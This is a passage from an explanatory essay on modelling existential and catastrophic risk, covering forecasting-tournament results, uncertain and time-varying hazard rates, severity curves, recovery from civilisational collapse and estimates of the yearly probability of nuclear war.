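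Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite the incentives. Several participants later blamed the format, which relied on slow written comments between mostly anonymous teammates.

There are reasons to be wary of both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long taken existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A separate survey of the public is more worrying, because asking for odds instead of percentages lowered its estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect on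 tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a hundred times smaller would change their estimates by a factor of ten thousand, far more than the gap between the groups.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had resolved, out of 172 by the Forecasting Research Institute's count. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better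 than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

The forecasters who were more accurate in the short run did not agree about long-run risk; the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. The experts did better on AI progress, which is some reason to take their AI forecasts more seriously. But predicting a benchmark score is very different from predicting extinction, and there is no good basis yet for discarding either group's forecasts, so a modeller should run the model with both.

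### When the rate itself is uncertain

If we run the model with two sets of numbers, averaging the hazards to combine the results gives the wrong answer, just as averaging a dictatorship's possible exit rates did.

Suppose the fatal hazard is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year (both figures are invented). The chance of surviving a century is 90.5% at the lower hazard and 13.3% at the higher one, so the overall chance is their average, about 52%. A constant hazard of 1.05% a year, the average of the two hazards, would give a survival chance of only about 35%.

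The gap arises because survival is evidence about the rate. Most of the worlds with a 2% hazard are gone after a century, so a world that is still there probably has the lower one:

| Years survived | Chance that the hazard is 0.1% | Average hazard next year | Chance of surviving this long | With a constant 1.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 72% | 0.63% | 66% | 59% |
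| 100 | 87% | 0.34% | 52% | 35% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.14% | 42% | 12% |

Economists use the same mathematics for uncertain interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers how much a dollar in the far future is worth today if nobody knows what the interest rate will be. He averages the discount factors, which correspond to survival chances here, rather than the rates. The effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest possible rate, because at any higher rate the distant dollar is worth too little to affect the average much.

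Sozou (1998) reached a similar result by starting from hazards in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*. If a promised reward has a known, constant chance of disappearing each year, its value should decline exponentially with the delay. Yet people in experiments behave as if the hazard falls as the wait gets longer, which Sozou explains by uncertainty about the hazard. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* shows that if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving t years is exactly 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1.05% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 8.7%, compared with about 1 in 36,000 at a known rate of 1.05%.

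As with exit rates, the program should draw the hazard once per run. In ten thousand runs of the example, about 5,000 get the 0.1% hazard, and 4,524 of those survive the century. The other 5,000 get the 2% hazard, and 663 of those survive, for a total of 5,187 survivors. If the program instead draws a new hazard every year, good and bad draws average out within each run and only about 3,480 survive, the same as with a constant hazard of 1.05%.

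A yearly draw is right for something that varies from year to year, such as the weather. If a level of danger lasts for several years before changing, the chance of survival depends on how long it lasts. In the example, redrawing every fifty years gives 43% survival, and redrawing every ten years gives 36%. For most catastrophic risks, the uncertainty is mainly about facts that stay the same, such as how hard it is to control an advanced AI system, so one draw per run is the better default.

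The draws for different hazards should also be correlated, because people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war too. One way to preserve this correlation is to pick one forecaster at random for each run and use all of that person's numbers.

The longer the period, the more the result depends on the lowest yearly rate the modeller allows. In the example, lowering that rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the probability of surviving a century from 52% to 56%, but raises the probability of surviving a thousand years from 18% to 45%. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between those two rates, so the thousand-year estimate is mostly an assumption.

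### Hazards that change over time

So far each simulated world has had a constant hazard. To see how much the shape matters, we can keep Ord's one in six for the first century and spread it over the years in four different ways. The shapes are invented:

| Shape | Yearly hazard | Catastrophe in the first 30 years | In the first 100 | In the next 100, if the world survives the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
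| Constant | 0.182% throughout | 5.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Rising | 0.021% at first, doubling every 20 years | 1.1% | 16.7% | Over 99% |
| Peaked | Climbs to 0.61% in year 30, back to zero by year 60 | 9% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Time of perils | 0.331% for 50 years, then 0.033% | 9.5% | 16.7% | 3.3% |

A *constant* hazard suits asteroids and eruptions, whose causes change little within a few centuries. For man-made risks, modellers use one mainly because they have only one estimate. The natural-extinction bound still holds if the rate varied, but it then limits the average rate over the past 200,000 years. The present risk could be unusually high even if that average is low.

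The case for a *rising* hazard is strongest where technology gives more people access to dangerous tools. Most of the tournament's teams expected it to become easier to make or alter pathogens, which would allow more people to build a dangerous one. Many also expected medicine to improve, so the net effect on the hazard is not obvious. A yearly probability cannot keep doubling indefinitely, because it cannot exceed 1. Long before it reaches that limit, the result depends on the doubling time rather than on evidence about the risk. A modeller who uses a doubling hazard should say when the doubling stops and why.

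*Peaked* hazards suit *step risk*, which comes from making a transition, such as the move to AI systems capable of takeover, however long it takes. Much of the danger has either materialised or passed once the transition is over. *State risk*, by contrast, builds up the longer the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as rival countries keeping nuclear weapons ready to launch. Nobody knows when a transition will come, so the simulation can draw a date for it in each run. The hazard then has a narrow peak in each run and a broad peak when averaged across runs.

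A *time of perils* is a limited period of unusually high risk, followed by much lower risk for those who survive it. The term describes the total hazard, whereas a single hazard can peak while others rise. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. His reasons include that cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and that small local supply chains could regrow after a disaster. Space colonies would also survive disasters on Earth, and AI systems that share our goals would block those that don't.

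Each of these is a forecast about technology that does not yet exist in the necessary form, so a model should assign the fall in risk a probability instead of including it in every run. Some of these technologies could also raise other risks. Shulman suggests that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The same police could keep a dictatorship in power for just as long, which would lower the risk of war by moving the world into a different absorbing state.

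Two forecasts from the same person can suggest how the hazard changes over time. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% within ten years and 10% within fifty (invented figures). The hazard for the first ten years is 1 − 0.97^(1/10), or 0.30% a year. For the next forty it is 1 − (0.90/0.97)^(1/40), or 0.19% a year, where we divide by 0.97 because the world has to survive the first ten years to face the rest. The drop could mean that the forecaster expects the hazard to fall, or that they think it is constant but don't know how high it is. In the earlier example with even odds of 0.1% and 2%, the average hazard fell from 1.05% to 0.14% over two centuries, although the hazard in each possible world stayed constant. A modeller therefore has to ask the forecaster which they mean.

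## Giving non-fatal catastrophes a size and an aftermath

When the yearly draw produces a catastrophe, the program has to set its size and, if anyone survives, the survivors' condition and how their prospects have changed. There have been many disasters with survivors but no human extinctions, so the hard part is extrapolating from these disasters to extinction.

### Grades or a curve

The simplest method is to sort catastrophes into a few grades, each with its own probability and consequences. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of 10% of humanity as a rough marker for a global catastrophe, the same threshold as in the forecasting tournament. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (Luisa Rodriguez) covers three harsher cases, in which 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people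 die. Only the last two also involve damage to infrastructure and climate.

Deaths alone don't determine how badly a catastrophe damages civilisation. Rodriguez counts civilisation as collapsed if nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, fail together for more than six months. She thinks a pandemic could kill half of humanity without causing this, because four billion people with undamaged infrastructure would keep the systems running in at least some places. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch, and others think collapse is likely at that death toll or a lower one. A modeller can allow for both views by giving each grade a probability of collapse.

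The alternative to grades is a continuous severity distribution. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a *power law*, in which large events are rarer than small ones by a fixed ratio. If an event has killed at least m people, the chance that it kills more than x is

P(deaths > x) = (m/x)^α

where α is the *tail exponent*. A smaller exponent means that very large events are more common. The table starts from an event that kills at least 1 million people and uses two exponents, both invented:

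| Chance of more than | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 10% | 32% |
| 100 million deaths | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion deaths | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 8 billion deaths | 0.0125% | 1.1% |

The two columns differ tenfold at 100 million deaths and about ninetyfold at 8 billion, roughly the whole of humanity. We can't tell from a short record which is right. The standard error of an exponent estimated from n events is roughly α/√n, so an estimate of 0.75 from twenty events is consistent with true values from about 0.4 to 1.1.

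### Why the curve has to stop

A power law has no upper limit, so without a cap some simulated wars would kill more people than exist. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average death toll would also be infinite. If we count every draw above 8 billion as 8 billion, the average is about 10 million deaths per event with an exponent of 1 and 178 million with an exponent of 0.5. With the exponent of 0.5, events that kill more than a tenth of humanity account for 85% of the expected deaths.

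The modeller also has to choose how the program handles draws above the cap of 8 billion. If it counts them as extinction, an exponent of 0.5 gives a 1.1% chance of extinction per event. If it discards them and draws again, extinction practically never happens, even though the data on past disasters are the same.

Even with a cap, the curve gives strange results near the cap. With an exponent of 0.5 and draws above the cap counted as extinction, 95% of the events that kill more than 90% of humanity kill everyone, because 7.2 billion and 8 billion deaths are close together on the curve. In reality, a catastrophe that had killed 7.2 billion people would still have to kill another 800 million, scattered across every continent, to cause extinction.

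In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson argues that if people differ little in their ability to withstand a disaster, an event slightly stronger than one that kills most of them would kill them all. If they differ a lot, a few are likely to survive even a much stronger event, and it could be worth building refuges to increase those differences. Hanson also argues that a disaster can do economic harm out of proportion to its direct damage, because a modern economy depends on many specialised parts that fit together. A curve fitted to deaths in past disasters contains no information about either effect at the scale of the whole species.

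Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020) offer a better structure in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They ask how a catastrophe starts, how it reaches global scale and how it reaches the last survivors. The probability of extinction is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probabilities of the second and third, each conditional on the step before it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous event has a 1% chance of starting each year, a 10% chance of then becoming a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it does. The fatal hazard is 0.001% a year and the hazard of a non-fatal global catastrophe is 0.099% a year. Halving either of the first two probabilities halves both hazards, while halving the third halves the fatal hazard but leaves the non-fatal one almost unchanged. Past outbreaks and wars provide some evidence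 on how often dangerous events start and spread, but there are no cases from which to estimate the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

### Reaching the last survivors

For that step, Rodriguez uses a simple calculation in which 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. The chance rises to 45% for 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% for eight groups of a million, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups that large would each have a 99% chance of dying out. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, or at a higher number if the climate is also damaged.

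In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Rodriguez doubts that either of two common stories about how the survivors would die could happen everywhere at once, though she thinks either could happen in some places. In one, a nuclear winter makes farming impossible for ten years and everyone starves. In the other, people fight over the remaining supplies until it is too late to plant crops. She thinks people in New Zealand, for example, could fish, eat seaweed and grow potatoes, and that a single group of about 300 could repopulate the world.

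The argument depends on how independent the groups are. If, to invent a figure, there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group, such as a persistent pathogen, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation between groups would make her calculation too optimistic. She also considers only about one generation and leaves out any second catastrophe, which a yearly model has to include.

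### Five parameters for the aftermath

| Parameter | What it measures | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | The share of humanity killed | The choice of state after the event |
| Lost progress | How many years technology and the economy go back | The time needed to reach a safe state |
| Speed of recovery | How fast survivors regain what they lost | The exit rate of the damaged state |
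| Extra danger | How much more likely another catastrophe is during recovery | The hazards in the damaged state |
| Lasting loss | What never comes back, such as easily mined coal | The hazards and prospects after recovery |

Deaths, damage to equipment and knowledge, and delays to progress need separate values because disasters combine them differently. A pandemic can kill billions and leave machines and libraries intact, whereas an economic depression kills far fewer people but can delay progress by years.

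The chance that a non-fatal catastrophe leads to a fatal one depends on both how long recovery takes and how much danger the damage adds each year. In the first section's invented example, the fatal hazard was 0.1% a year in a normal world and 1.1% in a damaged one. At those rates, the extra hazard during a ten-year recovery eliminates about 10% of the worlds that would otherwise have survived the decade. During a fifty-year recovery, it eliminates about 40% of the worlds that would otherwise have survived those fifty years.

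Lost progress can matter even if nobody dies. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* gives the example of a depression that sets the world back ten years when the yearly risk of a catastrophic collapse is 0.2%. Spending ten more years at that risk makes humanity about 2% less likely to settle other planets before such a collapse. If a collapse would reduce humanity's long-run prospects by a fifth, the depression lowers the expected long-term value by about 0.4%.

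This calculation assumes state risk, which builds up with time. If the main danger is a step risk, such as developing a particular technology, a delay only postpones it, and could help if people used the time to prepare.

A modeller can easily leave out lasting losses by accident, by returning every recovered world to the normal state as though the catastrophe had never happened. To represent used-up coal or a permanently hotter climate, the modeller needs a separate recovered state with its own hazards.

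### Civilisations that start again

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* applies these ideas to a sequence of civilisations. It starts from the premise that recovering once is not enough, because a rebuilt civilisation has to get through its own dangerous period and might collapse again. The post proposes three Markov models of increasing complexity.

The *cyclical model* has seven states. After a severe collapse, people are in a *survival* state until they reach a stable *preindustrial* society. From there they can advance to an *industrial* one, with technology like that of the first industrial revolution. The *perils* state begins when they have weapons or other technology that could make civilisation collapse again. A *multiplanetary* civilisation has at least two self-sustaining settlements that some disasters can't destroy together. The final outcomes are again *interstellar*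 and *extinction*, and extinction can happen from any earlier state. A civilisation that returns to a stage has the same chances there as its predecessors had.

In the *decay model*, those chances depend on how many collapses have already happened. Each new civilisation after a collapse is a *reboot*, and it usually has fewer resources than the last. The first might still have some coal, but later ones probably wouldn't have any worth mining. Crops also need phosphorus, which modern farming washes into lakes and oceans. The post estimates that phosphorus would last 260 to 1,390 years at current rates of use. If each civilisation used it at that rate for 100 to 200 years, there would be enough for two to fourteen civilisations.

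How bad a collapse is depends heavily on which of these two models is used, as a small example shows. Suppose every civilisation has a 40% chance of reaching safety, a 20% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of collapsing and starting again (all invented numbers, with recovery assumed to be certain). The chance of eventually reaching safety is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. It is still 67% after a collapse, so the collapse does no long-run harm. Now suppose that the chance of reaching safety halves with each reboot, while the chance of collapse stays at 40% and the chance of extinction rises to make up the difference. The chance of eventually reaching safety is then 50% at the start and 25% after the first collapse. The collapse removes half of that chance and extinction would remove all of it, so the collapse is half as bad as extinction.

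The *perils-focused model* divides the dangerous period into years of technological progress. The yearly risk can rise and fall as technology advances, and a disaster short of full collapse can set civilisation back a few of those years. The depression example comes from this model.

The same author, Arepo (2023), later simplified the cyclical model in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*. Arepo dropped the survival state because Rodriguez had concluded that people would almost certainly get through it, and separated our own time of perils from all later ones. Later civilisations would have to survive their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis and would have little or no fossil fuel, but they could learn from an earlier civilisation's technology and collapse.

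An online calculator based on the revised model gives these results for one early set of the author's own inputs:

| Starting state | Chance of an interstellar future | Loss compared with today, as a share of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Current time of perils | 0.52 | 0 |
| Preindustrial | 0.23 | 56% |
| Industrial | 0.27 | 48% |
| Future time of perils | 0.28 | 47% |
| Multiplanetary | 0.78 | −50% (a gain) |

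The author calls the inputs rough, warns against taking any single output too seriously, and claims no specialist knowledge. The numbers are still useful for seeing which assumptions matter. In this model, a preindustrial society has to pass through a future time of perils to succeed. Dividing its chance of success (0.23) by the chance of success from a future time of perils (0.28) gives about an 82% chance of getting that far, so rebuilding is fairly likely. Most of the loss comes from assuming that later times of perils are much harder to survive than ours. If they offered the same 0.52 chance as today, a preindustrial society's chance would be about 0.43, and the loss from falling back to that stage would be 18% of the loss from extinction instead of 56%.

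A second calculator implements the more complex models and needs about 65 parameters. With the author's pessimistic inputs, which are closer to their best guess, a fall to preindustrial technology lowers the chance of an interstellar future from 0.38 to 0.22. With the optimistic inputs, the chance falls from 0.70 to 0.59. With inputs from David Denkenberger, who co-founded an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters, it falls from 0.62 to 0.45. Such a collapse is therefore between 17% and 44% as bad as extinction, depending on which inputs we use.

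Neither calculator has separate states for advanced AI. The author thinks AI would probably lead quickly to extinction, to security or to neither, so it would be misleading to model it as a hazard that continues as long as the technology exists. Users can raise the extinction risk in the current time of perils, but the model doesn't track whether the transition to advanced AI has already happened.

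### Would the survivors rebuild?

*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* notes that some experts think preventing collapse or improving the chance of recovery should be a top priority, while others disagree. The most detailed case for optimism is a draft that Rodriguez wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

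In the draft, Rodriguez considers survivors who have lost both industry and farming. He expects farming to return quickly if the climate allows it, because people invented it independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of innovation. Rodriguez assumes that survivors starting from nothing would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise again, or 90,000 on a pessimistic view.

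They would in fact have a head start. Many of the world's 2.6 million libraries would survive even a nuclear war, and scrap metal would be everywhere. The largest American coal mine, which is near the surface, produced about twice as much coal in 2018 as all of Britain did in 1850. Rodriguez estimates a factor for each advantage or obstacle:

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
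| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. The average time to industrialise falls to between 100 and 3,700 years, or between 1,000 and 33,000 on the pessimistic view. But Rodriguez calls the largest factor, the one for institutions, very speculative. Without it, the main estimate becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

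The formula used earlier for the shelter and the trench, r/(r + h), turns these times into a chance of recovery. Here r is the yearly chance of recovering and h is the yearly chance of natural extinction. If recovery takes 30,000 years on average and the natural hazard is 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of recovery is 97%, the bottom of Rodriguez's range of 97% to 99.99%. With the strict upper bound of 1 in 14,000 a year as the hazard, it would be only 32%.

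The range is narrower than our knowledge justifies, because it includes only natural threats and assumes that survivors will always recover given enough time. If there is a 10% chance that survivors could never rebuild, the overall chance of recovery cannot exceed 90%. As with other uncertain exit rates, the program should determine once per run whether recovery is possible.

In a note added on publication, Rodriguez says that technological stagnation now seems somewhat more likely to her than when she wrote the draft, mainly because of extreme climate change, which could keep temperatures high for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. According to *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with current natural resources and below 90% if the accessible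 fossil fuels are gone.

Knowledge can also disappear while its products remain. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without knowing how to make the material, although they had fewer books than we have today. Small populations lose skills because few students surpass their teachers. They can also get trapped when harvests barely feed everyone, so nobody risks trying a new method. More generally, Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that the feedbacks that keep a system stable can keep it in a bad condition as well as a good one.

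Readers of Rodriguez's draft objected that recovery could be either faster or slower than it suggested. One thought rebuilding would take only about 200 years, because inventing things had been the slow part of history and survivors would already know that aeroplanes and cannons were possible. Another, replying to a similar claim, said that our civilisation had used up much of the cheap fuel and phosphorus that made growth possible. A third worried that expensive resources could do more than delay recovery, since an economy that never grows faster than its population stays poor. The survivors' knowledge is good evidence that they would recover some modern technology quickly, but weaker evidence that they could supply a whole industrial economy, which needs large amounts of energy as well as designs.

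Vasco Grilo thinks this debate has little practical importance because such collapses are extremely unlikely, at least without advanced AI. He puts the chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war kill half of humanity before 2050 at about 1 in 300,000. He also argues that pandemics don't directly destroy infrastructure, and that extinction through collapse would require two very improbable events, so its probability is negligible.

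The calculators' author replied that a collapse could leave people exposed to natural disasters for millennia. A civilisation short of metals and fuel might also have dangerous biotechnology for thousands of years before it had the resources to travel to the Moon again. This answers the argument about two improbable events well, because the second could be far more likely than the first once the world is damaged. It doesn't answer Grilo's estimate of the first event's probability, which would make the total risk tiny even if every collapse were permanent.

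Another objection to Grilo's low estimates is that even a small chance of error in his method could outweigh them. Suppose the method gives a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of permanent collapse, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10,000 (all numbers invented). That possible error raises the average to about 1 in a million, a thousand times the method's own estimate.

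## Nuclear war

Only one war has included a nuclear attack, in August 1945, when a single country had the bomb. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so modellers have to estimate the frequency and severity of such a war without any examples. They can estimate the frequency from the record since 1945, from models of how crises and false alarms could escalate, or from expert forecasts. Central estimates range from about 0.05% to 2% a year. Estimates of the chance that a nuclear war causes extinction differ far more.

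### What 81 years without a nuclear war can rule out

If the yearly probability h of a nuclear war were constant, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one would be (1 − h)⁸¹. That chance is 92% for an h of 0.1%, 44% for 1%, 8% for 3% and 0.02% for 10%. The record is therefore strong evidence against 10% a year, but it is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. The 95% upper bound on h is 3.6% a year, the value at which 81 years without a nuclear war would have a 5% chance.

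Below that bound, the estimate depends on the rule we choose. After n years without a nuclear war, Baum's engineering rule gives 1/(3n), or about 0.4% a year. If we instead start by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average after those n years is 1/(n + 2), or 1.2%.

### Counting near misses

Near misses provide more data than the catastrophes themselves. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* shows how to estimate risk from them using the example of the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before its crash in July 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of its tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have seen the danger in advance by multiplying these frequencies by the chance of a fire and a crash, estimated from other aircraft.

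The simplest estimate of the yearly hazard of nuclear war multiplies the frequency of major crises by the chance that a crisis ends in war. Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, counts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the only major crisis in the 66 years from 1955, a frequency of 1.5% a year. The chance of war is harder to estimate. President Kennedy later put it between one in three and even for 1962, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. Kennedy's odds imply a hazard of 0.5% to 0.8% a year, and Bundy's imply 0.015%.

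Hellman's own estimate is about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He argues that 10% is too high, given that there has been no nuclear war so far, and that 0.1% is too low. At 0.1%, the world could probably continue as it is for about a thousand years. It would go through about fifteen crises like the Cuban one in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. But this lower limit assumes that Bundy's estimate of a one in 100 chance per crisis was wrong, since at that rate fifteen crises would have only a 14% chance of producing a war. Hellman had earlier estimated 0.02% to 0.5% a year for a full-scale war from a single failure mechanism, and he considers that range a lower bound on the total.

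Historians disagree about how close a Soviet submarine came to firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo after American ships dropped practice depth charges, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would fire it. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the submarine never came close to firing. The paper collects 60 historical incidents and sorts the routes to nuclear war into 14 scenarios, but does not estimate a probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war.

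*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the risk that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. Its model follows the American warning procedure. A signal from one sensor system leads to a first conference, and confirmation by a second system leads to another. If the warning still looks convincing, there is a third stage, in which the president decides whether to launch. Between 1977 and 1983, there were 43 to 255 first-level conferences a year and zero or two at the second level. The United States has no known case of the third stage, but a Norwegian research rocket caused a roughly equivalent alarm in Russia in 1995. Under the model's assumptions, a single unresolved signal can be enough to reach the leaders during a crisis.

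Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. There is almost no data on the last steps. For a step that has never gone wrong in n trials, the model uses the flat starting assumption described above, so the average chance that it goes wrong next time is 1/(n + 2). One alarm is known to have reached a leader, and it did not lead to a launch, so the chance of a launch after the next such alarm is one in three on average. Oddly, assuming fewer false alarms in the past raises the estimated chance that each new one escalates, because the estimate is then based on fewer harmless alarms.

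These assumptions probably make the estimate too high, but the model also leaves out deliberate attacks, unauthorised launches and every other pair of nuclear rivals. Barrett and colleagues note that their median is close to Hellman's 1%, but they took the frequency of crises from his work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

### What experts expect by 2045

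In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. If the hazard is constant over 21 years, these medians correspond to 0.24%, 0.05% and 0.50% a year. The middle half of the experts gave answers from 1% to 18.5%, or 0.05% to 0.97% a year.

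Forecasts of this kind can be inconsistent. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, or 0.051% a year. That is slightly above the 0.048% a year from the 2024 survey, although the tournament question required about eighty times as many deaths. The two groups had different members and answered at different times, but at any one time, reaching the higher death toll can't be more likely than reaching the lower one.

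Short-range forecasts can differ even more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how, in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Event | Yearly probability |
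|---|---|---|
| Record since 1945 | Any nuclear attack in war | 0.4% or 1.2%, depending on the rule; probably below 3.6% |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | About 1% (0.33% to 3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | Median 0.9%, mean 2% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

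Some of the difference comes from the definitions. A war that kills 100,000 people counts in the first row but not in the last two. If an invented 40% of nuclear wars kill more than 10 million people, the experts' estimate of 0.24% a year corresponds to 0.61% a year for nuclear wars of any size.

The other main reason is how each method treats steps that have never happened. Barrett and colleagues' model assigns a substantial probability to leaders launching because they have faced the decision so few times. Forecasters with low estimates pointed to the decades without nuclear use and argued that most leaders are rational and want to avoid catastrophe. They also doubted that a war would kill 10 million people, since that would take an extensive attack on major cities.

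None of the three methods is clearly best, so a modeller could draw one of their estimates at random for each run. The yearly chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people would then be 0.05%, 0.24% or 1%. The chance of at least one such war in a century is 5% at the lowest rate, 22% at the middle one and 63% at the highest.

### Calm years and crisis years

The risk varies widely around these yearly averages. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis contained more than 10% of all the nuclear risk since 1955, which would make it at least 88 times as risky as the average other month. Barrett and colleagues' model assumes that a US–Russian crisis lasts 13 to 30 days and that the chance of one starting in any year is most likely about 2%. In the model, the world spends on average less than 0.2% of its time in such a crisis, but these periods account for about half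 of the risk.

A yearly model can fit a month-long crisis inside one step, but it needs a separate state for a confrontation that lasts for years. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares nuclear risk to Russian roulette, with one pull of the trigger every fifteen years before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and one a year during the war. If the gun has one bullet in six chambers, the hazard rose from about 1.1% to 17% a year. Even at 17%, the chance of three years without a nuclear war is 58%, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence against his figure.

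Recent years may have been more dangerous. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, lists the war in Ukraine, Israel's military operations in Iran and elsewhere, worsening relations between the United States and China, and repeated crises on the border between India and Pakistan. Nearly all nuclear states are modernising or expanding their arsenals. *Extinction of the human species* also mentions the non-renewal of New START, a treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear forces.

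A model of nuclear war can include a calm state and a crisis state. In the following example, all the inputs are invented. The yearly hazard of nuclear war is 0.1% in calm years and 2% in crisis years. If no war happens, a calm world has a 4% chance of entering a crisis the next year, and a world in crisis has a 25% chance of returning to calm. If we ignore the small effect of the wars themselves, crises last four years on average, and about 14% of years in the long run are crisis years. Those years contain about three-quarters of the risk. The average hazard across all years is 0.36% a year.

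| Starting point | Nuclear war within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2.7% | 29% |
| Crisis | 8.6% | 34% |
| Constant hazard of 0.36% | 3.6% | 30% |

Starting in a crisis triples the risk of nuclear war over a decade but makes little difference over a century, because most crises pass. A modeller can therefore use a constant hazard to estimate the chance of nuclear war within a century, but needs both crisis and non-crisis states to estimate what happens while another danger is peaking.

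The median expert in the survey gave a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and the United States before 2030 that kills at least 500 people, and thought it would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The yearly hazard may more than triple while the fighting lasts. In the example above, the hazard is twenty times as high in a crisis, but the risk over ten years is only about three times as high. Williams and colleagues warn that the survey answers don't measure cause and effect, because an event can change a forecast by revealing that relations were already bad.

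The overall forecasts already include the chance of crises, so adding crises separately would count them twice. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought it would multiply the risk by 2.3. Combined with the 5% overall forecast, this gives a risk of 11.5% if there is an invasion and about 2.8% if there isn't. The calculation is rough because it mixes medians from different sets of respondents, but it shows that the hazard for calm years has to be well below the average.

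### From one bomb to 2,000

The next step is to decide how large the war is. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes four scenarios for future research: a single detonation, a regional war with 150 warheads, and exchanges of 400 and 2,000 warheads between larger powers. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would use their whole arsenals, but according to the report, they are more likely to use about half.

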